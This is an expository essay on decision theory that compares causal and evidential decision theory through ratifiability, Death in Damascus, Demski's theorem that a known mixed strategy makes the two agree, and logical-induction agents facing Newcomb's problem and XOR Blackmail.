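Throughout deliberation, edt is 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. If the agent settles on act 1, its causal expectations end at 1 and 0. Act 1 is then ratifiable and CDT recommends it, while EDT still favours act 2. The agent could make the theories agree by coming to doubt the demon, but it began by giving a wrong prediction no chance. If it later raised that chance, it would be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that together guarantee a loss. Someone could get a bet that the demon is wrong from the agent for nothing, then sell it back once the agent thought it had some value. Skyrms concludes that no coherent and continuous process of deliberation can make the two theories agree from every starting point.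 He allows that a defender of agreement might deny that a fully rational agent could have these starting beliefs.

Newcomb's problem turns out differently. Skyrms proves that if an agent knows it will maximise causal expected utility, whatever it learns before acting, and knows how it will break ties, then it is already certain it will choose a ratifiable act. This is because an act that is best given each of several pieces of information is also best given only that one of them will arrive. In Newcomb's problem, the agent must therefore be certain that it will take both boxes. The conditional expectation of one-boxing is then undefined, so EDT does not recommend a different act. But this gives an evidentialist little support, because the agent must know that it follows CDT.

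### When no act is ratifiable

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. Suppose the agent wins if the coins differ, and its opponent, who predicts it correctly 90% of the time, wins if they match. If the agent supposes it will show heads, it expects the opponent to show heads too, and so would do better with tails. The same reasoning applies if it supposes it will show tails, so neither act is ratifiable.

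A mixed strategy, which draws an act at random with set probabilities, can restore a ratifiable option. Suppose the agent shows heads with probability h, and the opponent foresees h but not which act will be drawn, and so shows heads with probability 0.1 + 0.8h. If h is one half, the agent expects the opponent to show heads or tails with equal probability. The agent's two acts are then equally good, and no other mixture is better, so the even mixture is ratifiable.

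If the agent's beliefs vary continuously with the mixed strategy it chooses, at least one mixed strategy is ratifiable. To prove this, let B(m) be the set of mixed strategies that have the highest causal expectation after the agent updates on having chosen m. This set is never empty, and it is convex because any mixture of equally good best strategies is also best. Continuity ensures that a limit of best strategies is itself best. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some m belongs to its own B(m), which makes m ratifiable. In matching pennies, B(m) contains only "always tails" when h is above one half and only "always heads" when h is below it. At exactly one half, B(m) contains every mixture, including m itself.

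Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, argues that needing mixed strategies is no more a defect here than in game theory. He uses a shell game devised by Skyrms. A very good predictor puts 10 cents under shell 1 if she expects the agent to choose it. If she expects shell 2, she puts $10 there and $100 under shell 3. If she expects shell 3, she puts $20 there and $200 under shell 2. Choosing shell 1 is the only ratifiable pure act, and it earns 10 cents. But choosing shell 2 with probability two thirds and shell 3 with probability one third is also ratifiable. This mixture is worth about $73, provided the predictor foresees only the probabilities and uses them to pick her own prediction at random. Harper recommends choosing the ratifiable option with the highest causal expectation on the agent's present beliefs. Where no option is ratifiable, he accepts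 that CDT makes no recommendation.

EDT would choose a different mixture in the shell game because it counts the choice of mixture as evidence about where the money is. With that evidence included, the best mixture of shells 2 and 3 gives shell 2 a probability of about 48% and is worth about $83. But once the agent knows which mixture it has chosen, the draw gives no further evidence about the prediction, and both theories assign the same value to each shell. Demski's 2017 theorem, which uses ratifiability, concerns agents that already know which mixture they have chosen.

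All this depends on what the agent can do with its random draw. Skyrms warns that randomising may carry a penalty, that a predictor might detect it, or that the agent might foresee the result. Schwarz imagines an agent that has to hide from Death, who predicts its hiding place with 60% accuracy, while Death's sister kills anyone who is unsure what they will do. No pure act is ratifiable, and an agent that deliberates until it is undecided will be killed. Schwarz wants a decision theory to cover such cases too, since it should be usable as instructions for building an ideal agent.

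### Death in Damascus

Schwarz's hiding problem is a variant of Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced into decision theory in 1978. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* tells the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. He rides all night to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there. Death had not expected to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

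To turn the story into a decision problem, let survival be worth 100 and let the journey to Aleppo cost 1. Death chose his city yesterday by predicting the agent, and he is never wrong, even about an agent that decides by a random draw. Let q be the agent's probability that it will go to Aleppo. Since Death is always right, q is also the probability that he is in Aleppo. Then

cdt(stay) = 100q

cdt(go) = 100(1 − q) − 1.

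An agent certain that it will stay has q = 0, so it values staying at 0 and going at 99. If it is certain that it will go, it values staying at 100 and going at −1. Neither act is ratifiable. The two acts have equal value only when 100q = 99 − 100q, which gives q = 0.495, where both are worth 49.5.

An agent can reach this point by deliberating. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, describes a process from Skyrms that resembles the deliberation Eells described, except that the agent recalculates causal expectations instead of conditional ones. Under one rule, the agent multiplies each act's probability by the ratio of that act's expectation to the average, on a scale where the worst outcome counts as zero. An agent that begins 10% confident of going to Aleppo assigns a value of 10 to staying and 89 to going. Its confidence that it will go rises to 47.6%, then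 to about 49.5%, where it remains.

Evidential deliberation can also settle on a ratifiable act, as it does in Huttegger's models of Newcomb's problem. The correlation between the act and the prediction need not disappear for this to happen. Whether the correlation weakens enough in time depends on how fast the agent's self-examination reduces it compared with how fast the agent moves towards taking only one box.

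In Death in Damascus, EDT needs no such process. Death will be in whichever city the agent chooses, so edt(stay) = 0 and edt(go) = −1, and EDT recommends staying. The article *Death in Damascus* explains that an EDT agent expects to die in either city, so it picks the more comfortable place to spend its last day.

The disagreement remains even if the agent knows that its own probability of going is exactly 0.495. CDT still values both acts at 49.5, and EDT still values them at 0 and −1. Suppose instead that Death foresees the probabilities but not the draw, and picks his own city by a separate draw with the same probabilities. The chance that he is in Aleppo is then 0.495 however the agent's draw comes out, so EDT also values both acts at 49.5. The agent knows its own policy equally well in both versions, but Death's location correlates with the agent's draw only in the first. Demski responds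 to the version with perfect foresight by saying that the agent should treat Death's choice as downstream of its own.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use this version against CDT. They value life at $1,000, so the equilibrium is a 49.95% chance of going to Aleppo, and they assume that a CDT agent tosses a mental coin with those odds. Death has also foreseen how the coin will land, so the agent dies wherever it goes. *Death in Damascus* records a further objection, which Yudkowsky raised in conversation with Joyce. As part of the same decision, the agent is offered a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if it survives. At equilibrium the agent thinks that either act would give it about an even chance of survival, so it buys the ticket, which never pays.

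### Joyce's reply

Joyce denies that cases like these show that CDT gives bad advice. On his account, CDT constrains both the agent's act and the beliefs from which it acts. He compares an agent that acts on its first calculation to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at her face-down card. An agent's inclinations are evidence it already has access to about what its acts would cause, so it should take them into account until they provide no further evidence. In Death in Damascus, the agent must therefore end up assigning probability 0.495 to going to Aleppo. The two acts then have equal expected utility, so the agent may stay, go, or toss a coin of any bias. Soares and Levinstein permit less with their mental coin, because they require the agent's behaviour to match its beliefs.

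Joyce's main target is Andy Egan's Murder Lesion case. An agent can shoot a despot, which is worth 10 if the shot hits and −30 if it misses, or hold fire, which is worth 0. A lesion gives people the nerve to shoot but also makes them miss. The agent initially gives itself a 20% chance of having the lesion, so CDT values shooting at 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Egan concludes that CDT recommends shooting, even though two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion and miss. Joyce answers that when the agent notices that shooting looks best, it becomes more confident that it will shoot, and so more confident that it has the lesion. Deliberation ends when the probability of the lesion reaches 25%. Shooting is then worth 0, the same as holding fire, and CDT permits both. EDT, using the initial figures, values shooting at about −16.7 and recommends holding fire.

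If the act remains evidence about the lesion at that point, neither choice is ratifiable. Deciding to shoot would raise the probability of the lesion above 25%, and deciding to hold fire would lower it below 25%. Joyce accepts this but rejects ratifiability as a separate requirement. An act's causal expectation already averages its expectations given each decision the agent might make, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each decision is. Penalising the act again for being unratifiable would count the same regret twice. The agent knows that it will regret whatever it does, but it doesn't yet know whether the regret will be warranted. Rabinowicz once thought that stability should carry some weight, but he also came to hold that it gives an agent no reason for or against an option. Harper disagrees, because committing to an unratifiable act produces evidence that the commitment was a mistake.

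Joyce has a good answer to Egan, since the first calculation did leave out evidence that the agent could easily have used. But the objection about the ticket still stands, because the agent wants to buy it in the very belief state that Joyce prescribes. More deliberation won't help an agent that is certain it will die and still thinks each act offers an even chance of escape. Joyce's version of CDT also permits going to Aleppo, which EDT forbids when Death foresees the draw, so in that case the two theories disagree even about which choices are allowed.

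### When several acts are ratifiable

Both acts in the nice demon case are ratifiable, and the agent would prefer the one that yields 2. This suggests a rule of choosing the equilibrium with the highest expected utility. Demski gives a case in which that rule brings back the mistake that ratifiability was meant to prevent. In it, an agent does not know whether it is a smoke-lover. Smoke-lovers enjoy smoking, but they assign a value of −1,000 to being smoke-lovers, whether or not they smoke.

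In a simplified version of the case, smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover and −20 to anyone else. Suppose the agent is 99% likely to be a smoke-lover if it smokes and 50% likely if it abstains. If it supposes that it will smoke, smoking adds 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, so smoking is ratifiable. If it supposes that it will abstain, smoking would add 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so abstaining is ratifiable too. Including the −1,000 for being a smoke-lover, the smoking equilibrium has an expected utility of about −980, and the abstaining equilibrium has one of −500. The proposed rule therefore selects abstaining. But almost all of the advantage comes from the agent being less sure that it is a smoke-lover, and abstaining doesn't change whether it is one.

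Demski's first remedy is to apply CDT to the choice between equilibria, using the same beliefs to evaluate all of them, so that no equilibrium is rated higher because choosing it would be good news. But the result depends on which beliefs are used. In the example, smoking has the higher causal expectation if the agent's probability of being a smoke-lover is above two thirds, and that probability depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to smoke. It should smoke if it begins more than about 34% confident that it will, and abstain if it begins less confident. Updating the beliefs on which equilibrium the agent will choose only raises the original question again. Demski concludes that choosing an equilibrium has no good solution of its own, because it is the same problem as choosing an act, which the agent can solve only from within some equilibrium. Two agents with the same utilities and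 the same evidence about smoking could therefore each know their own policy and choose ratifiably, yet act differently.

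## The theorem that a known policy makes the two theories agree

Demski's 2017 theorem concerns an agent that has settled on a mixed strategy and knows which one. EDT and CDT then agree on the value of every act, provided that nothing besides the strategy influences which act the agent draws. It doesn't matter how the agent picked that strategy from among several ratifiable ones.

Demski began by complaining that people often compare the two theories by giving CDT a causal model and EDT a set of probabilities, without checking that the probabilities could have come from that model. The theories may then disagree only because they were given different problems. Some rule about inputs is necessary because, as Vassend (2022) points out in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, the theories stop differing if each side may justify its probabilities however it likes. Demski's rule is that both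 theories get the same Bayes network, interpreted as a causal model in CDT and only as a set of probabilities in EDT.

### When the agent has observed every cause of its act

In a Bayes network, a variable's parents screen it off from everything that is not downstream of it. Suppose the agent has observed all the parents of its act A, and write pa for their values. For any state k of the background,

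P(k | A=a, pa) = P(k | pa).

The left side is the weight EDT gives to k. The right side is the weight CDT gives to k, because deleting the arrows into A leaves everything upstream unchanged. So cdt(a) = edt(a) for every act, including those the agent will not choose. Demski infers that any argument for one theory over the other must involve a cause of the act that the agent has not observed.

In Newcomb's problem, the output of the agent's algorithm is such a cause, since the agent can't inspect it before deciding. Demski proposed that the agent may still know enough about itself to produce the same screening off.

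### Adding a node for the decision

He adds a node D to the network, with an arrow to A. The value of D is the mixed strategy the agent selects, so if D = d, the agent performs act a with probability d(a). Upbringing, a lesion or an algorithm may influence D, and a predictor may have observed D or its causes. The theorem needs four assumptions, in which ε is a small positive number.

- Maximization: the agent gives an act a probability above ε only if no other act has a higher expectation, by edt for an EDT agent and by cdt for a CDT agent.
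- Exploration: the agent gives every act a probability of at least ε.
- Ratifiability: the agent calculates these expectations from beliefs that already include the mixed strategy it selects.
- Implementability: A has no parent except D.

For the proof, take any mixed strategy d and suppose the agent knows that D = d. Exploration ensures that each act has a probability above zero, so every conditional expectation exists. Since D is the only parent of A,

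P(k | A=a, D=d) = P(k | D=d).

Putting this into the formula for EDT gives

edt(a) = Σ P(k | A=a, D=d) · E(U | A=a, k) = Σ P(k | D=d) · E(U | A=a, k) = cdt(a).

The same acts therefore have the highest expectation under both theories, and d satisfies the assumptions for an EDT agent exactly when it satisfies them for a CDT agent. Vassend describes the tickle defence and Jeffrey's ratifiability as ways for EDT to imitate CDT by conditioning on whatever confounds the act with the outcome. Here, EDT imitates CDT in the same way by conditioning on D, which the agent knows.

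The equation shows that the two theories agree in value for any strategy the agent knows it has adopted. The theorem's conclusion about choice is more limited, because two agents may adopt different strategies within the permitted set. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give an example in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, where an agent plays against an opponent who samples from the agent's own policy. Each player gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. "Always a", "always b" and choosing a with probability one third are all ratifiable. An EDT agent could settle on one of these and a CDT agent on another.

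There may also be no strategy that satisfies the assumptions, and Demski later acknowledged that he had not proved that one always exists. The fixed-point argument for a ratifiable mixture relies on continuity, and without continuity there may be no such mixture. Suppose the agent wins at matching pennies by showing the opposite side from its opponent, who shows heads whenever the agent's chance of heads is at least one half, and tails otherwise. An agent whose chance of heads is at least one half should switch to tails, and any other agent should switch to heads. The two theories agree in this case only because neither permits any strategy.

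### Newcomb's problem with a known mixture

Suppose that Newcomb's predictor can read the agent's mixed strategy but can't foresee which act the agent will randomly draw from it. She fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the agent's chance of taking one box. Half of the people she meets take one box 99% of the time, and the other half take both boxes 99% of the time. Her predictions are right about 98% of the time.

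| What the agent knows about itself | Chance the box is full if it takes one box | Chance the box is full if it takes both | EDT's values for one box and both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.02% | 1.98% | $980,200 and $20,800 |
| It takes one box 99% of the time | 99% | 99% | $990,000 and $991,000 |
| It takes both boxes 99% of the time | 1% | 1% | $10,000 and $11,000 |

According to EDT, an agent that does not know its own strategy gains almost $1 million by taking one box. Once it knows its strategy, the draw is no evidence about what is in the box, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more under both theories. With ε set at 1%, only the strategy in the bottom row satisfies Demski's assumptions. The two theories also agree in the twin prisoner's dilemma if the twins use the same mixed strategy but draw separately. Whatever the twin's known chance of cooperating, the agent expects $1,000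 more from defecting.

Not everyone would accept this as Newcomb's problem. Neal imagines that half of the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the groups apart perfectly. She predicts one-boxing for the first group and two-boxing for the second, and is right 80% of the time. A participant who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the predictor predicted one-boxing, and so knows that the prediction will be right if the draw gives one box and wrong if it gives two. This violates Neal's condition that the predictor's accuracy should look the same to the participant whichever act is chosen. The example does satisfy a weaker condition he considers, which requires only that her overall accuracy should look the same.

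Nozick excluded such cases in his original article by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds the stipulation unmotivated. It would also make the problem trivial for Demski's agents, which always randomise a little and so would always find the box empty.

### When self-knowledge is only approximate

Demski saw a possible objection to the exact theorem. His assumptions don't specify how an agent chooses between tied acts, but they require it to choose each one with the probability it expected. A fully specified version of EDT or CDT might break ties in a fixed way, such as always showing heads. That agent would have no ratifiable choice in ordinary matching pennies, and one could blame this on ratifiability rather than on the tie-breaking rule.

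In reply, he gave a second version in which each theory has a fixed rule for turning beliefs into a mixed strategy. The rule must be continuous, so that small changes in belief never make the strategy jump, and it must pick the best act whenever that act leads by more than ε. The agent no longer has to know its strategy exactly. If d* is the strategy it will in fact adopt, it need only rule out every strategy d for which

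|ln d(a) − ln d*(a)| > ε

for some act a. Every strategy it still considers possible then gives each act a probability within a factor of e^ε of the true one. The act can still be evidence about D, and through D about the background, but the evidence is weak. Learning the act can multiply the probability of any background state by at most e^(2ε) and at least e^(−2ε). As ε shrinks, both limits approach 1, and the gap between edt(a) and cdt(a) disappears.

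How precisely an agent must know itself depends on the stakes. Suppose an agent thinks its chance of taking one box is equally likely to be 50.5% or 49.5%, and the predictor knows which it is and fills the box only if it is 50.5%. Taking one box then raises the probability of the million from 49.5% to 50.5%, which is worth $10,000, so EDT still favours one box by $9,000. Knowing each probability to within one part in 5,000 would guarantee that EDT favours both boxes. The result doesn't cover an agent that knows its own tendencies only roughly, such as the agent with 90% reliable introspection in the smoking case.

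Demski uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that stable strategies exist. If an agent expects to adopt a strategy d, applying its decision rule to its beliefs yields a strategy f(d). If f is continuous, the theorem guarantees that some d satisfies f(d) = d, and an agent that expects to adopt this strategy will adopt it. The argument works for both EDT and CDT but, as Demski acknowledges, it does not show that their equilibria are close together. He adds that one could construct rules for both theories that come within ε of any equilibrium of the exact theorem, but this does not determine what two given rules will do. In the game with the copied policy, a CDT agent might be stable near "always a" and an EDT agent near "always b", even though either agent, given the other's beliefs, would value the acts almost as the other does.

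### From agreement to a single counterfactual

In *XOR Blackmail & Causality*, Demski (2017) argues that counterfactual reasoning has so many free parameters that it can support almost any answer intuition favours. He wanted to keep only the part that reduces to something we understand and to write off the rest as "counterfactual-of-the-gaps". If conditional and causal expectations coincide for an agent that knows itself, counterfactuals might require nothing more than conditional probability.

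This requires treating self-knowledge as part of rationality. Demski justifies the requirement on the grounds that CDT needs self-knowledge too, since Joyce's answer to Egan's Murder Lesion case relies on the agent knowing its own inclinations. Causal decision theorists therefore can't defend CDT as the theory that copes when self-knowledge fails. When it does fail, CDT does better in some cases and EDT in others. Lewis worried about agents with poor introspection, but Demski doubted that advanced AI systems would face any fundamental barrier to introspection.

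Demski suggested several tools for Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, including choosing a whole policy in advance, bargaining, predictable exploration, and devices that lead agents to an equilibrium that is good for all of them. Even if agreement between the theories would show that there is one notion of counterfactual, the inference can be no stronger than the four assumptions.

### Ranking acts or ranking mixtures

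Demski's agents select a mixed strategy, yet the maximization assumption compares single acts. The theories come apart again if they compare strategies. Let p be the chance of taking one box under some strategy, and let the predictor fill the opaque box with probability p. Before the agent knows its strategy,

edt(p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

cdt(p) = 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − p),

where q is the agent's present probability that the box is full. EDT recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0. Neal, who credits this version to Scott Aaronson, remarks that it preserves the point of Newcomb's problem.

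Demski concedes that ranking strategies in this way would invalidate his conclusion. He replies that EDT could rank them only by conditioning on each value of D, and an agent that knows D = d gives every other value probability zero. He is right that an EDT agent can't know its strategy and rank the alternatives at the same time, but this doesn't show that it should acquire the self-knowledge first. An evidentialist could rank the strategies while undecided, adopt the best one, and only then come to know it. In the shell game, the mixture chosen this way differed from the ratifiable one.

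The order matters for what the agent earns. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Bell and colleagues use, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one under any given policy. A policy that takes one box with probability p has an expected reward of 10p + 5(1 − p). The only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time, which yields 5, while taking one box every time yields 10. Ranking acts therefore excludes the better policy before the difference between EDT and CDT matters.

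### Influences that reach the act after the decision

Demski regards implementability as the shakiest of his assumptions. Suppose an agent decides to abstain from smoking with probability 99%, and its decision is independent of whether it has the lesion. The lesion, which 20% of people have, overrides one in ten decisions to abstain. The agent knows its mixed strategy exactly, but the probability that it has the lesion is still about 73% if it smokes and 18% if it abstains. With the utilities used earlier, EDT values smoking at about −63 and abstaining at −18, while CDT values them at −10 and −20. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* gives a similar example, in which Newcomb's predictor bases her prediction on both the agent's inclination and whether the agent will follow through.

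Demski responds by redrawing the network. Under what he called the law of logical causality, if an event changes the probability that a self-knowing agent gives to its own act, the agent must treat that event as an effect of the act. A prediction of the random draw then counts as an effect of the draw, so both theories recommend taking one box when the predictor foresees the draw. Demski uses CDT here in the broad sense, with logical counterfactuals instead of physical ones.

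The law is easier to accept for predictions than for lesions. It would make a lesion that someone has had since birth an effect of smoking today, and CDT would then agree with EDT that the agent should abstain. A causal decision theorist has good reason to reject agreement on those terms. Copies raise another problem. If two identical deterministic agents each treat the other's act as an effect of their own, no single Bayes network can represent both views, because its arrows cannot form a loop. Demski accepts that each agent should think of itself as controlling its copy. The arrows then describe one agent's point of view rather than the situation they share.

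Implementability closely resembles an idea in earlier work on causal models. In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that the dispute over Newcomb's problem depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. According to Stern's summary of their view in *Decision and Intervention* (2019), an agent that maximises conditional expected utility will follow CDT's advice if it represents itself as intervening, and EDT's if it does not. Demski's random draw has the same role as the intervention, so objections to their proposal are worth checking against his.

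Schwarz raises one such objection in his blog post *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*. The causes of the agent's choice may fully determine it, and Newcomb's predictor may be fallible only because she has poor access to those causes. The agent then still has a decision to make, but it has no independent random step to treat as an intervention. He also considers an agent that is uncertain about the chances. On one hypothesis, an intervention and an outcome each have a chance of 0.9, and on the other, each has a chance of 0.1. The two are independent on either hypothesis, but if the agent considers the hypotheses equally likely, learning that the intervention has occurred raises its probability for the outcome from 0.5 to 0.82. Demski's agent avoids this correlation because it knows the chance of each act, but it must know the real chance and not merely the one it intends.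 If its random number generator might be biased, and the bias might be connected with something it cares about, its act is again correlated with that thing.

Stern identifies another gap, which arises even when the agent has observed every cause of its act. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because smoking then explains the low weight and makes a more dangerous genetic condition less likely. Smoking cannot change the baby's genes, but given the oracle's news it is evidence about them, and it remains evidence even if she knows her own policy. Demski's proof therefore also requires that the agent has observed no effects of its act. To repair the link between choice and intervention, Stern requires that every option have the same chance until the agent decides. He does not claim to show that real choices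 meet this requirement.

### What exploration measures

CDT can calculate the value of an act from the network even if the agent will never perform it. Only EDT needs exploration, because it would otherwise divide by zero when an act has probability zero. For the agent that takes both boxes 99% of the time, edt(one box) is the value of taking one box as a result of the random draw.

This may not be the value the agent wants to know. In a comment on Demski's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the consequences of an act often depend on the reason for it. If an agent defects against someone because of a random experiment, that person may forgive it and cooperate later, whereas deliberate defection would end the relationship. The conditional expectation exists, but it gives the wrong answer about deliberate defection. Demski agreed, but still thought that exploration reveals something about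 the structure of counterfactuals. Schwarz makes a related point about interventions. If random electrical fluctuations in an agent's muscles sometimes cause it to take one box, the fluctuations are independent of its disposition, as an intervention should be, but the agent cannot choose them.

Exploration can also be a bad idea. Demski imagines red doors that may conceal monsters able to destroy the universe, and the only way to find out is to open one. An agent that opens every kind of door with some small probability will eventually open a red one, which no sensible agent would want to do. We can drop the exploration assumption by defining conditional expectations for acts of probability zero as limits, but the other three assumptions remain.

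### Whether learning can justify implementability

Demski returned to implementability in 2018, arguing that an agent that learns about its situation by trying different acts will see anything that varies with its random draws as an effect of them. It cannot discover that such a thing was really a cause of the draws. This explains why a learner would come to believe in implementability, but it doesn't show that the belief is true, since an agent whose lesion biases its experiments would reach the same conclusion and be mistaken.

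Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, supports the connection with the principle that an agent should not be able to correct its counterfactuals systematically. Supposing something true should lead to the truth, so an agent's forecasts for the acts it actually takes should not keep erring in the same direction. His example is an unfair game of matching pennies. The opponent sees the agent's coin before playing, so the agent always gets 0, although the other side of the coin would have won 1 against the opponent's actual play. An agent whose counterfactuals hold that play fixed comes to expect 1/2 from either side of the coin, so it refuses a sure 1/4 for not playing and keeps getting 0. An EDT agent expects 0 from playing and takes the 1/4.

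Demski rightly blames the agent's counterfactuals rather than excusing the agent because the game is unfair. But the example does not count against CDT in the narrow sense. The opponent moves second, so her play is an effect of the agent's, and CDT would not hold it fixed. Death in Damascus with perfect foresight is a better test, because there CDT does hold Death's location fixed. It still values each city at 49.5, even though the agent dies every time.

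Demski's other argument comes from research on tiling, which asks when an agent would keep its own decision rule instead of replacing it. The results he discusses assume that the utility the agent expects before it knows which act it will select equals the utility it expects from the act it does select. This holds if cdt(a) = edt(a) for every act the agent might take. It also holds if the agent can always predict its act, but we cannot require that in every situation. For example, someone might offer the agent $100 minus an amount that grows with how strongly it expected to do what it does, so that it earns more when it predicts its act less well. The assumption could also hold because errors in different expectations happen to cancel out. Demski therefore claims only that having cdt(a) = edt(a) for every such act is sufficient for the assumption. He calls none of these arguments watertight,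 and says that they support implementability only in so far as they support CDT=EDT, so they cannot serve as independent evidence for that premise of the theorem.

They also do not cover acts the agent stops taking. If an agent never performs an act again, no experience will correct its beliefs about what would follow, so an EDT agent and a CDT agent could settle on different acts and both keep forecasting correctly. This happens in XOR Blackmail, the problem facing Fallenstein's share-trading agent, where an EDT agent pays and a CDT agent refuses. Demski had already added a note to the 2017 theorem that its framework could not express this problem. He had been prepared to dismiss violations of implementability as cases in which the environment unfairly prevents the agent from experimenting. In XOR Blackmail, implementability fails without any apparent unfairness, and paying still seems to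 have no influence on the scandal.

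## Agents that learn to predict themselves

Demski's theorem assumes that the agent knows its own mixed strategy. An agent can't learn this by running its own program on the decision it faces, because the program would have to run itself again, and so on forever. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help either. The agent's act follows logically from its source code and its situation, so if the agent is certain of those, the probability axioms require it to be certain of its act too. Demski argued that people who make the usual claims about Newcomb's problem overlook this difficulty. The correlation that an EDT agent is supposed to notice holds between the outputs of two computations, so we need a theory of uncertainty about computations before we can say whether the agent would notice it.

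Logical induction is such a theory, and agents that use it seem to acquire the necessary self-knowledge without being specially designed to. In *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT*, Demski cites these agents as a reason to think his assumption is less demanding than it looks.

### Beliefs as market prices

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and improves them as if they were market prices. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defined the idea and showed how to compute one. Each sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The sentence's probability on day n, written Pₙ, is the price at which the inductor will buy or sell that share. A slow deductive process proves theorems one after another. The inductor must set its prices so that no reasonably fast program can compute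 a trading strategy that earns unbounded profits while risking a limited amount. This is weaker than requiring that nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent, since it covers only the Dutch books that a fast program could find.

If an inductor kept pricing shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents as n increased, a trader could sell them every day and make more and more money. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, provided that no fast program can predict the digits. The inductor learns about itself in a similar way. Some sentences are about its own prices, or about a program that consults them, and a trader could exploit any lasting error in the prices of those sentences too. These guarantees hold only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical.

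An inductor can also supply its own randomness. Let Sₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its price on day n, Pₙ(Sₙ), is below some small number ε. Traders would buy Sₙ if its price were clearly below ε, because it would then be true, and sell it if the price were clearly above ε, because it would then be false. The price therefore settles very close to ε, and no fast program can predict which side of ε it will fall on. Sₙ is true on about a fraction ε of days, much as if a biased coin decided it.

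### Two agents built on one inductor

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where logical induction originated, discussed two simple agents that use an inductor to make decisions. They called them LIEDT and LICDT, after the two decision theories. Both agents explore on the days when Sₙ is true, by taking the act they least expect to take when exploring. In the long run, this makes them take each of k available acts on at least a fraction ε/k of days. On all other days, they take the act with the highest expectation, which they calculate differently:

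LIEDT: Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ=a)

LICDT: Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ=a, Sₙ).

Here Aₙ is the act on day n, Uₙ is the resulting utility, and Eₙ is the expectation according to the inductor's prices. LIEDT conditions on the act. LICDT conditions on the agent taking the act as exploration, much as a medical researcher might look only at patients who were randomly assigned a drug. Conditioning on exploration was supposed to remove the correlations that lead EDT to take one box.

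LICDT's formula contains no do-operator, and the agent isn't given a causal model. LICDT counts as a version of CDT only if random trials reveal what an act causes, and assuming that they do is close to assuming implementability.

### Newcomb's problem against an equal

Demski's first theorem about these agents concerns a predictor who uses the same inductor as the agent and fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the inductor's probability that the agent will take one box. On a convenient scale, the expected utility is

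Uₙ = 10 · Pₙ(one box) − I(one box),

where I(one box) is 1 if the agent takes one box and 0 if it takes both. LIEDT eventually takes both boxes on every day when it is not exploring.

The inductor can look up p = Pₙ(one box), and conditioning on the day's act doesn't change p. Exploration gives the inductor data about both acts, so its expected payoff approaches 10p − 1 given one-boxing and 10p given two-boxing. Two-boxing is therefore better by 1 whatever p is. The agent's knowledge of p screens off the prediction from the act, just as the node D does in the 2017 theorem.

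This greatly lowers the agent's average utility. If the agent explores on 2% of days, p ends up near 1% and it averages about 0.09. An agent that took one box on 99% of days would average 8.91.

The result changes if the predictor foresees what the agent will actually do, even when the agent is exploring. Taking one box then yields a utility of 10 − 1 = 9, and taking both yields 0. LIEDT and LICDT learn these utilities and take one box.

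The agents' choice depends on whether the predictor has information about the act that the agent lacks, not on how many mistakes she makes, although Demski describes the two cases as involving a fallible and a perfect predictor. In the first case, with p at 1%, the predictor is right about 98% of the time, but both agents take both boxes because all her accuracy comes from knowing what the agent already knows about itself. Suppose instead that she has information the agent lacks and predicts each day's act, exploratory or not, with accuracy R. One-boxing is then worth 10R − 1 and two-boxing 10(1 − R), so both agents take one box once R exceeds 55%. Even a predictor who is wrong 40% of the time can therefore bring about one-boxing.

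### XOR Blackmail

Demski's second theorem concerns XOR Blackmail, which Fallenstein's share-trading agent faced in an earlier form. Each day there is a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the agent 2. As before, a researcher can predict both the disaster and the agent. She sends a letter asking for 1 if either the disaster will happen or the agent would pay on receiving the letter, but not both. Logicians call this relation "exclusive or" (XOR). The disaster and the agent's response to the letter can combine in four ways.

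| What the agent would do with a letter | Disaster | Letter sent | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Yes | No | −2 |
| Pay | No | Yes | −1 |
| Refuse | Yes | Yes | −2 |
| Refuse | No | No | 0 |

An agent that always pays has an expected utility of 0.01 × (−2) + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.01 per day, compared with −0.02 for one that always refuses.

Once a letter has arrived, EDT recommends paying, as it did to the share-trading agent. CDT holds the probability of disaster fixed at some value q, so it values paying at −2q − 1 and refusing at −2q, and recommends refusing. Demski proved that LICDT, unlike CDT, learns to pay. It bases its expectations on the days when it received a letter and explored. On those days there was a disaster whenever it refused and none when it paid, so it learns to expect −1 from paying and −2 from refusing. Random exploration doesn't remove this correlation, because the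 researcher foresaw the result of the exploration and took it into account when deciding whether to write.

Demski adds, without proof, that LIEDT also pays a perfect blackmailer and that both agents refuse a fallible one. If the researcher knows only the agent's probabilities, an exploratory payment is no evidence about the disaster, so it just loses the agent 1. If she predicts the response itself with accuracy R, R must be slightly above 99% before either agent finds paying worthwhile. Below that level, most letters that reach a refusing agent result from the researcher's mistakes, because disasters are so rare.

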